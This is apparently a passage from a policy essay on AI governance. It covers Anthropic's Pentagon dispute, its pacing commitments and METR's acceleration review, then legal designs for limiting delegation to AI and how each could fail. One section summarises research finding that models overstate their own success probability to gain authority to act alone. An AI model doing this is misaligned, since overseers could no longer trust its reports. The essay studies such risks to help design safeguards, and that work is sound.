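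In the same week that Anthropic gave up its duty to pause, it refused to drop its ban on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The ban was part of a contract worth up to $200 million that the Pentagon had awarded Anthropic in 2025. In January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use", and in late February he gave Anthropic until the 27th to agree.

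Amodei declined on 26 February. He argued that current AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, so this limit was conditional on evidence rather than permanent. The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally applies to foreign suppliers it distrusts. Within hours OpenAI announced an agreement to provide models for the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI said the agreement had similar limits, but accepted the language about lawful use.

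Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they were probably retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation under another law while it considered the case.

This commitment held by the test used for the others. A government wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction and threatened serious harm to its business, but Anthropic kept it. The restriction was unusually easy to monitor, because dropping it meant agreeing to new contract wording while reporters were watching. Keeping it also cost much less than a pause would have. Anthropic's revenue was then running at about $14 billion a year, so it could survive without the Pentagon's money, whereas falling behind in building better models would threaten the whole company.

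But the restriction bound only Anthropic. If society wanted to keep unreliable AI out of autonomous weapons, one supplier's refusal could do little more than delay the military until another supplier was ready. Pentagon officials also objected, fairly, that a private company should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. A company that can refuse dangerous uses can also refuse legitimate ones, and voters cannot remove its executives. Congress could settle the matter by prohibiting certain uses, but until it does, most of the uses that worried Amodei will remain lawful.

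### Who controls Anthropic, and who can change that

Whether Anthropic would refuse again depends on who controls it. It filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, and the shares began trading in November, so it now has many owners who may prefer fast growth to caution. Two arrangements limit their influence.

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elect a majority of the company's board and may not directly hold its stock. They resemble independent central bankers, since they gain less than investors do from fast growth. Anthropic's seven founders have a holding company that owns a single share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except those board seats, according to Fortune's October 2026 article *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...*. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and they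 can do so without losing that vote. Their control ends only after the number of founders in the holding company has stayed below three for 90 days.

Public shareholders cannot vote the founders' share away, because they hold less than half of the votes. The trust's power has no end date, but it is less secure because others can amend it. When Anthropic first described the trust in 2023, it disclosed that large enough supermajorities of shareholders could change it without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the new filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If he is right, the trustees can choose most of the directors who supervise the founders, but the founders can prevail in a serious dispute as long as their staff support them. McCallum's objection to central bank contracts therefore also applies to the company's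 bylaws.

The arrangement therefore does more to shield the founders' decisions from investors than to check those decisions on society's behalf. It may still help, since founders who care about safety can forgo revenue without fearing a shareholder revolt. But the trust did not prevent Anthropic from dropping its duty to pause, perhaps because the trustees agreed with the change. The trustees also face the same competitors as everyone else at the company. In Mowshowitz's reading, the filing's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and Anthropic told investors that it would lose to competitors if it failed to do this.

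### The threshold of November 2026

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for progress sped up by AI. The company meets it if it makes, or expects to make, progress in a single year that would have taken two without much help from AI. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and further acceleration must seem likely. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article written with an AI system, sets out these conditions and describes how Anthropic came to declare that it had met them.

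METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had been checking Anthropic's figures. It accepts no payment from AI companies, though they give it access to their models. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey with loosely framed questions. From August to October, METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press).

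That estimate is rough. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if one includes models from other companies. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Most of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower.

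METR also criticised what Anthropic had told the public in August. The published risk report acknowledged that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company wrote there that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

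A threshold of two is hard to apply when the measurement could be anything from 1.1 to 2.9. A company that doesn't want to have crossed it can usually find a respectable analysis that puts the figure lower. The public cannot easily check that analysis, because Anthropic had the right to redact METR's findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR's researchers had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster. This may be true, and it shows how a race can make a safety commitment harder to verify.

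Anthropic's statements to investors then changed quickly. On 26 October it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it said that it had met the threshold. It based this on its general pace and the models it expected to build, not on the performance of its existing models. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, so readers had to compare versions of a stock-market filing to learn of it.

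It makes sense for the rule to rely on expectations, because benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished, and a company that waited for them would always respond late. But forecasts are harder for outsiders to judge than measurements, and Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected.

### What meeting the threshold required

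The policy does not oblige Anthropic to stop anything when the threshold is met. The company plans to record all critical AI development and use AI to search the records for suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of whether its models share its aims, and reports with outside review. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". On 10 November it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

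Larger steps followed on 30 November, when Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait longer if its security was still not good enough. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. It was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security, in addition to the dozens already moved (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). It had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

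These are real sacrifices for a company that had just sold shares to the public and whose American rivals are rarely more than a few months behind or ahead. They are better evidence of restraint than any sentence in the policy. But Amodei presented them as voluntary first steps towards the law he wanted, not as consequences of the threshold, and the policy did not require the delay. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Anthropic would do the same the next time it crosses a threshold, or whether it would have done so this time without one.

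### Companies that ask to be bound

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies urged the US government in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, Amodei (2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly in *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

The Trump administration was not persuaded. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, told Amodei to go ahead and slow down, since "you guys are the frontier", and to stop pretending he needed permission. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, also said that safety was the companies' responsibility, according to Saunders (2026) in *AIPolitics 29*.

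Amodei returned with a more detailed plan in November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, but proposes a law with five elements. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, describes them in detail:

- Companies would assess the risks of every frontier model when they start to train it or use it internally, not just when they sell it.
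- Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the models and could block a training run as well as a release.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with nearly the same access as employees, much as bank examiners do.
- After training a much stronger model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.
- An agency would hold back models that reached certain capabilities without matching safeguards.

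Anthropic adopted a version of the waiting period at once, but set it at 14 days rather than 60 to 90. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026) attributed the gap to pressure from investors and rivals. Amodei called the wait an experiment and said it might get longer. The gap is a rough measure of how much more restraint the company would accept if its rivals had to accept it too. Constantin noted that a day before Amodei's announcement, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for the latest advance in its own models.

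In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) found the offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. He supposes that six more generations of models might come between the start of runaway self-improvement and dangerous capabilities, in which case six waits of 14 days would add up to 12 weeks.

Even that overstates the delay, because researchers can go on using the previous model while they wait. The time that a company really loses is:

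time lost = length of wait × (1 − 1/s)

Here s is the speed of research with the new model divided by its speed with the old one. If s is 1.5, a 14-day wait sets the company back by less than five days, and a wait of 60 to 90 days sets it back by 20 to 30. If s is 3, the delays grow to more than nine days and 40 to 60 days. A waiting period therefore slows development more as AI does more of the research, whereas a fixed fine deters less as the gain from breaking a rule grows. Companies would also have more reason to evade the wait, for example by claiming that a new model was not much stronger than the last. Under Anthropic's voluntary version, Anthropic decides which of its models count.

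Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, objects that slowing down only American companies cannot provide enough time. He thinks making superintelligent AI safe would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so he wants a pause as soon as possible and then negotiations on an international deal. If he is right about how long this would take, a 90-day wait would be much too short. Amodei's plan makes more sense if a few extra months of safety research at each step would be enough.

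OpenAI published its own essay hours after Amodei's. In it, the company called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, which companies would raise only as safeguards proved effective. It also disclosed that it had paused training of its most capable models in September. But as Parekh points out, the essay specified no waiting period, role for government or means of enforcement.

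Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reported that Sacks dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture". He meant that Anthropic was trying to shape regulation for its own benefit. In October, he had complained about a bill he attributed to Anthropic that defined frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reported that he conceded some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable, but said its computation threshold was low enough that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

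The charge is worth taking seriously, because a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can afford audits and resident evaluators more easily than a start-up can. A waiting period that applied to every company could also preserve the current ranking, with Anthropic near the top. Other parts of the plan fit the charge less well. A wait that applied only to models that advance the frontier would slow the leaders and let the others catch up. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block his own company's training runs, and he opposes letting a federal law override stricter state laws or shield companies from lawsuits, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Legislators could reduce the risk of capture by exempting smaller developers and having someone other than Anthropic draft the rules.

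Sacks replied earlier that companies can slow down by themselves. This is true for delays of six weeks and 14 days, but much less convincing for longer ones, since Google and Anthropic both gave competition as a reason for dropping promises they had each made alone. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the reception of Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic as chilly. Democrats are preparing AI legislation in the Senate and will control both houses of Congress from January, but a bill will still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

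## Rules that could limit delegation to AI, and how each would fail

A legislature that wants to limit delegation to AI, and not just how fast companies build it, has at least six options. It could reserve some decisions for people, license AI systems for particular uses, make permissions expire, set standards of evidence, require offices to keep trained staff, or join a treaty. Each has some precedent, and each is likely to fail in a different way. If legislators write down the first signs of failure in advance, those signs will be harder to explain away later.

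### Lessons from administrative law

Legislatures have long delegated decisions to bodies that know more than they do. Congress can't work out the safe dose of every chemical, so it creates agencies to do it, and judges review agency decisions they only partly understand. Caputo (2025) draws on this experience in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* He is mainly interested in using AI to regulate AI, but a benefits office that uses AI to assess claims has the same two problems. The system may have expertise that its overseers lack, and it may pursue goals they didn't intend.

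American law requires Congress to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and to be explicit when it delegates a major question. Caputo suggests similar limits for AI, with people keeping close control over matters such as military uses of autonomous systems. Judges who can't tell whether an agency reached the right answer can still check that it considered the evidence and gave its true reasons, not ones it invented afterwards. Agencies must also publish draft rules and consider the public's comments, which brings in local knowledge. But Caputo also warns against delegating too little, because if Congress tried to do all of its agencies' work, it could no longer function as a representative legislature.

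The duty to give reasons is the hardest of these to transfer to AI. A court can order an agency to hand over its files, but an AI system can produce a plausible reason for any decision, and nobody may be able to check whether that reason influenced the result. Caputo hopes that methods for inspecting models will eventually reveal more about AI than anyone can learn about an official's motives, but frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

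A vague principle also restrains very little. The Supreme Court struck down parts of one law in 1935 for giving the president too much discretion, and it has upheld almost every delegation challenged on that ground since. A statute that required an AI system to "serve the public interest" would probably restrain it just as little.

### Decisions that only people may make

A statute or constitution could list decisions that no AI system may make, such as sending someone to prison or taking a child from its parents. Article 22 of the GDPR is the nearest precedent, and European judges have enforced it even when companies had plausible excuses. Voters can understand a list, and they would probably notice if a government repealed part of it.

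Governments are therefore more likely to redefine the decisions. Suppose the law lets only a judge set a prison sentence. The justice ministry buys software that calculates a "starting point", then asks judges to explain in writing any sentence that differs from it by more than a tenth. A few years later, nearly every sentence falls within that range, though the law hasn't changed. The first signs would be words such as "triage" and "starting point" in purchasing contracts, long before a defendant complained. Legislators could require courts to publish how far sentences depart from the software's figures.

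Putting the list in a constitution would make it harder to repeal but also harder to correct. For example, a list written in 2016 might well have included reading medical scans.

### A licensing body

An independent agency could examine and license each system before an office lets it make a particular kind of decision, and suspend the licence if the system performs badly. Drug regulators work this way. The record of central banks suggests that officials with secure jobs can sometimes resist political pressure. An agency can also revise its requirements faster than a legislature can amend a list.

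But the applicants will employ most of the experts. When the US Federal Aviation Administration certified the Boeing 737 MAX, it let Boeing employees do much of the checking, and the agency did not fully understand a new flight-control system. That system contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people.

An AI regulator could face a wider gap between its own abilities and those of the systems it oversees. Rost's *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that delegation to bodies such as central banks works because the people who delegate can monitor performance and take the power back. Both become harder if a system is far more capable than its overseers, and people can always cite its superior abilities as a reason to let it decide more. The regulator would then rely on the developer's tests or on another AI system. Legislators should worry once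 the regulator stops running its own tests.

An American agency would also be vulnerable to pressure from the president, who can probably dismiss its leaders after the ruling in *Slaughter*. Removing a director soon after she refused a licence would be a clear warning, and a year-long vacancy would be a less obvious one.

### Authority that expires

Permission to delegate decisions to AI could expire after, say, two years unless an agency renewed it based on new evidence. Supporters would then have to justify the delegation again, instead of critics having to argue for ending it.

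Renewal easily becomes a habit, though. Congress passed the Patriot Act weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. It kept extending the other two until March 2020, when they lapsed because the House, the Senate and the president could not agree. The expiry dates gave critics regular chances to object, but only those two provisions expired for good. For AI, the signs of routine renewal would be "temporary" extensions and applications that reuse old evidence.

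A regulator can also take authority back before it expires, as California did with Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. On 11 November 2026 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from freeways, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". Three had entered an active construction zone on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. According to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026), Waymo must provide sufficient evidence that its cars can handle such situations before they can return to freeways. Waymo pointed out that nobody had been hurt and that its cars had hit nothing.

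According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the DMV added a restriction to Waymo's permit instead of withdrawing it, so the taxis kept running on city streets. Taking back this authority was easy because another driver had filmed one of the mistakes, passengers had other ways to travel, and the freeways were full of people who still knew how to drive. A benefits office that had dismissed its caseworkers would have none of these advantages.

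Even so, the DMV did not act at the first sign of trouble. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that cars kept entering construction zones despite earlier restrictions and corrections. Waymo itself had paused freeway rides in several cities in May to fix the problem.

### Evidence fixed in advance

A law could set the standard of evidence for delegating a decision to AI before anyone sees the results. For example, it might require that an AI system wrongly stop fewer benefits than trained caseworkers do, in a trial conducted by someone with no stake in the outcome. The rules on recombinant DNA show that limits can loosen as evidence arrives, at least where experiments answer the main question quickly.

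Such a standard needs data that companies may not have to provide. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, faced this problem when it compared driverless cars with human drivers. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), companies must report crashes to federal regulators but not the miles they drive. Only Waymo volunteers its mileage, so nobody can calculate how often its rivals' cars crash.

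Regulators also shouldn't rely on a system's own assessment of itself. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, study an AI system that reports how likely it is to succeed at a task and may act alone if the figure reaches a threshold. Suppose its training rewards accurate reports but also rewards acting alone. If its true chance of success, p, is below the threshold, t, it scores best by reporting t whenever:

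g > c(t − p)²

Here g is the reward for acting alone and c is the weight on accuracy. With t = 0.9, c = 1 and g = 0.04, the system scores best by overstating its chances on any task where its true chances are between 70% and 90%. Lovén and colleagues found this predicted overstatement in three families of open-weight models. One remedy they propose is to separate roles. A company that sells a system and also reports its error rate has much the same incentive to overstate the system's reliability.

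A single threshold has another drawback, which is that a system just above it gets full authority and one just below it gets none. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, would adjust the system's influence gradually as outside validation accumulates:

action taken = w × AI's recommendation + (1 − w) × established method's recommendation

If the AI forecasts 1,000 hospital admissions and the hospital's usual method forecasts 800, giving the AI's forecast a weight w of 25% means planning for 850. In Dixon's simulations, this approach did better than five simpler policies in most conditions. When the AI was persistently poor, a policy that immediately moved back towards the established method did better. The formula doesn't work for choices with no middle option, such as whether to fire a missile. It also requires an established method that people can still use.

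A government under pressure may find it easier to weaken a standard than to abolish it. It could postpone the trial, leave out the hardest cases, or compare the AI system with overworked staff.

### People who can take over

Delegation is premature if people can't take the authority back, so a law could require offices to keep enough people with the skills to do so. A benefits office, for example, might have to switch off its software for one week a year and have caseworkers handle every claim. Armed forces have some experience protecting old skills. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars, then brought the subject back in 2015, partly for fear that an enemy could disable GPS. The Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching it, which helped the Naval Academy bring it back.

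Spare staff look like waste in any year without an emergency. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, reports that AI support cut radiologists' reading workload by 44% in a large Swedish trial. A hospital that saves that much reading will be tempted to train fewer radiologists, and a health ministry short of money may exempt it from a duty to keep them. Early signs that the duty is weakening would include cancelled drills and a rise in the average age of qualified staff. Average age is more informative than headcount, which can hold steady for years after a hospital stops recruiting.

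### A treaty with verification

None of these domestic rules restrains a foreign rival. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) regards the inspection systems for nuclear and chemical weapons as the strongest precedents for a binding AI treaty. International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors track countries' nuclear material, and inspectors could similarly track the specialised chips that companies use to train advanced models.

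Counting chips would help verify a limit on training but not a limit on delegation, because an army could hand its choice of targets to software that runs on a handful of chips. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which examines how a state could credibly promise to use powerful AI with restraint, notes that researchers have not yet solved several technical problems in proving to another country that an AI system follows a given rule.

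*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) is more hopeful, at least about superintelligence, and argues that a treaty would need little enforcement once leaders understood that a race endangered everyone. In the earlier example of two hospital groups, delegating alone earned 4, while each group earned 3 if both kept human review. Suppose instead that delegating alone is so dangerous that it is worth only 2.5, with the other payoffs unchanged. Each group then does best to keep human review if it is more than two-thirds confident that the other will too. Inspections would help by raising that confidence, even if nobody could punish a breach.

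This may describe a race to superintelligence, if leaders agree about the danger. It probably doesn't describe faster logistics or target selection, where an army expects to gain by being the only one to delegate. Rivals can also leave a treaty. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Suspended inspections can be a useful warning, as those under New START stopped almost six years before the treaty expired.

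| Design | Precedent | Likeliest failure | Early sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions reserved for people | GDPR Article 22 | Redefinition | "Triage" and "starting points" in purchasing contracts |
| Licensing body | Drug regulators, central banks | Capture, or override by a president | Agency relies on applicants' own tests |
| Authority that expires | Patriot Act provisions | Routine renewal | Temporary extensions on old evidence |
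| Evidence fixed in advance | Recombinant DNA rules | Delay, or a softer standard | Hard cases disappear from the trial |
| Trained staff | Navigation by the stars | Exemption to save money | Cancelled drills, ageing staff |
| Treaty with verification | Chemical Weapons Convention | Exit by rivals | Suspended inspections |

Legislators could combine these designs, but the six rules would not be independent safeguards. Rost points out that checks on power that normally work separately can weaken together if they all depend on the same ability to oversee. For example, if the last people who understood a benefits system retired, nobody could judge its licence application, its renewal or its trial results.

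### Letting AI enforce the rules

AI might itself serve as the outside enforcer that societies lack. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) describes the possibility of AI systems that run companies and commit not to build models beyond certain capabilities without adequate safeguards, as long as others do the same. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes "treaty bots", third-party systems that could verifiably enforce an agreement between two countries. For example, two governments might give such a system control of a large deposit, which it would pay to one side if the other broke the agreement. Elections and the prospect of industry jobs would not influence its enforcement.

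But the arrangement is credible only if neither government can switch the system off. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* acknowledges that a user could defeat some commitment devices by shutting down the agent. A government that keeps the power to shut the system down can still give in to temptation. If it gives up that power, it has delegated authority it can't take back, which is what it was trying to prevent.

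Mistakes would also be harder to stop. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an automated American air-defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. Its operators had a minute to override it but trusted the system. If an enforcer could not be overridden, people would not have even that chance to stop a mistake. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also warns that treaty bots could enforce an agreement indefinitely, even if both sides came to regret it.

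Anything that makes promises more credible also makes threats more credible. A country could program its weapons to attack unless a neighbour gave up territory, and the neighbour could no longer hope that the country would change its mind. If each country expected the other to do this, each would have a reason to do it first. *Demonstrating Restraint* also raises the worry that if a country can make binding promises about its AI, adversaries might coerce it into making particular promises.

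Within a country, strict enforcement could keep bad laws in place. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) argues that perfect enforcement by AI could obstruct legal reform and give great power to whoever controls the systems. American prohibition of alcohol ended in 1933 partly because so many people had ignored it. If software had caught every drinker, the law might have seemed successful for longer.

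A safer option is software that can block an action but never take one. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) describes such a gate. An AI system can plan freely, but it can't carry out a high-risk action until it has collected signed confirmations from several independent sources. Each confirmation is valid only for that action and soon expires. Before the system could stop someone's benefit payments, for example, the gate might require a payroll record from the employer, proof that the claimant received a letter, and a caseworker's signature. If any of these is missing, the payments continue.

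This works best where doing nothing is fairly safe, so it would suit decisions about benefits better than dispatching ambulances. Salfeld-Nebgen accepts that someone still has to decide which actions are high-risk, and that a harmful plan could be made up of steps that each pass the gate. A caseworker could also sign without reading the file, and the gate would not detect it.

### The price of binding too tightly

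A rule that keeps out dangerous systems can also keep out systems that would have prevented injuries. Waymo calculates that, over 271.3 million miles up to June 2026, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been (0.67 per million miles instead of 3.77). At those rates, a fleet that drives 100 million miles a year would have about 310 fewer injury crashes annually than human drivers, so a state that kept the fleet off its roads for two extra years would have about 620 more.

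Waymo has an interest in this result, but IIHS found a similar reduction of 81% in injury crashes over an earlier 50 million miles. The benefit varied between cities. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's own comparison excludes freeways, so it doesn't contradict the DMV's order. A regulator can limit a system to the conditions where the evidence is good.

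Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety offices, complained in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while "quietly accepting" deaths caused by human drivers. Politicians have a reason to share this bias, because reporters learn the name of anyone a driverless car kills, but nobody can identify the people who would have lived if a permit had been granted sooner.

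*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported breast screening or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every scan. AI-supported screening found 80.5% of cancers and standard screening found 73.8%, with no increase in false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were slightly rarer in the AI group, but chance could explain this. The trial did not show how many lives the extra detection saves.

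A radiologist also still read every scan in the study, so it did not test AI alone. The software decided whether one radiologist or two should read a scan, and it helped them spot suspicious areas. A law requiring two radiologists per scan would have prohibited this better method, while a law requiring one would have allowed it. Legislators can avoid some of the drawbacks of a limit by reserving the decision itself for people without fixing every step that leads to it.

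The rest of the loss is unavoidable, and whether to accept it depends largely on how easily people could take the authority back. A state that admits driverless taxis too early can restrict them within days. It could not act that quickly against a system that had replaced the only people able to do the work, so it should demand stronger evidence before allowing one.

### Would the public defend a limit?

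A limit needs defenders long after the officials who adopted it have left office, and people who are uneasy about AI might defend it. In surveys by the Pew Research Center, the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI rose from 37% in 2021 to about half in 2023 and stayed there for the next two years. But someone who thinks companies are developing AI too fast may still want her tax refund sooner, and she can support a limit in a survey without giving anything up.

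Opposition to a technology can still become lasting policy. In 1978 Austrians voted 50.5% to 49.5% against starting up a completed nuclear power plant at Zwentendorf. Parliament banned nuclear power within weeks, though the temptation to use the finished plant was real. The Chernobyl disaster in 1986 won over many people who had voted for the plant, and parliament put the ban into the constitution in 1999. Austria also had plenty of hydropower and could import electricity, some of it from its neighbours' reactors, so most voters gave up little because of the ban.

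Opponents of delegation have no single project to vote on, as opponents of a nuclear plant might. People will meet AI in many small decisions, often without knowing it, and some will come to rely on it. The most dependable defenders of a limit are probably groups that are already organized and have something to lose, such as caseworkers' unions, radiologists and disability charities. But each round of delegation reduces the number of caseworkers, leaving fewer people to defend the limit when it most needs defending. A scandal could lead many more people to join the opposition, as Chernobyl did with nuclear power. Without one, public opposition seems more likely to help pass a limit than to keep officials applying it.

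### Ten years of one rule

Suppose a country passes a law in 2027 that requires a human decision before any benefit is stopped. Each year, software flags 100,000 payments that look wrong. A caseworker spends an hour on each, checking payroll records and calling the claimant. If each caseworker works 1,500 hours a year, the office needs 67 caseworkers.

The first test is a recession in the third year. The ministry tells the office to find savings, so the office sets the software to flag 200,000 payments and cuts the number of caseworkers to 40. The caseworkers now have 18 minutes for each file and stop making phone calls. Parliament has not changed the law. An auditor could see the problem from the minutes spent on each file, but the law does not provide for an auditor.

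In the fifth year, a better model arrives. In a trial, it wrongly recommends stopping 2% of the flagged payments, while caseworkers, who have only 18 minutes per file after the third year's cuts, wrongly stop 4%. On 200,000 files, that is 4,000 mistakes instead of 8,000. Ministers say that the law is hurting the people it was supposed to protect, and they appear to have new evidence, which is the best reason for lifting a limit. But if the same caseworkers would make mistakes in only 1.5% of files when they had an hour for each, they would still be better than the model, and the case for automation would depend on the cuts.

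Two years later, a neighbouring country automates its whole system and announces large savings. This embarrasses ministers, although the two countries aren't strictly rivals, since welfare offices don't compete for customers and one country's success takes nothing from another. The ministers exempt benefits below €100 a month from the law. They could have waited for better evidence. Robodebt ran for about four years before Australia's government conceded a case, so early savings are poor evidence of how many people have wrongly lost money.

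A new government takes office in the ninth year after promising a smaller state. It has the votes to repeal the law but doesn't need them, because the ministry issues guidance under which a caseworker "decides" when she approves a list of 50 cases. Forty caseworkers object, and few claimants hear about it. By the end of the tenth year, software is stopping benefits even though the law is still in force.

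A different statute might have worked better, mainly by changing the government's incentive to understaff the office. It could require payments to continue until a caseworker has made a valid decision. Suppose half of the flagged claimants are ineligible and stopping one payment saves €3,000. A caseworker who spends an hour on each file, and so reviews 1,500 a year, would stop 750 payments and save €2.25 million. That is far more than her salary, so in a recession a finance minister would want more caseworkers.

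He would also want faster ones, so the statute would need to have an outside auditor plant files with known mistakes. If the office missed too many of the mistakes, its decisions for that quarter would be void and it would have to return the money. The statute could allow automation for two years at a time, but only after the auditor's trial showed that a model made fewer mistakes than caseworkers given a full hour. The office would also have to keep enough caseworkers to take over again. Ministers in the fifth year could then have acted lawfully on good evidence, and would have had no reason to use a bad comparison.

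The government of the ninth year could still repeal the audits or appoint a friendlier auditor, but it would have to do so publicly, and claimants' lawyers could use the previous auditor's figures against it. A determined majority could still make the change, but it would be much harder to make through office guidance.
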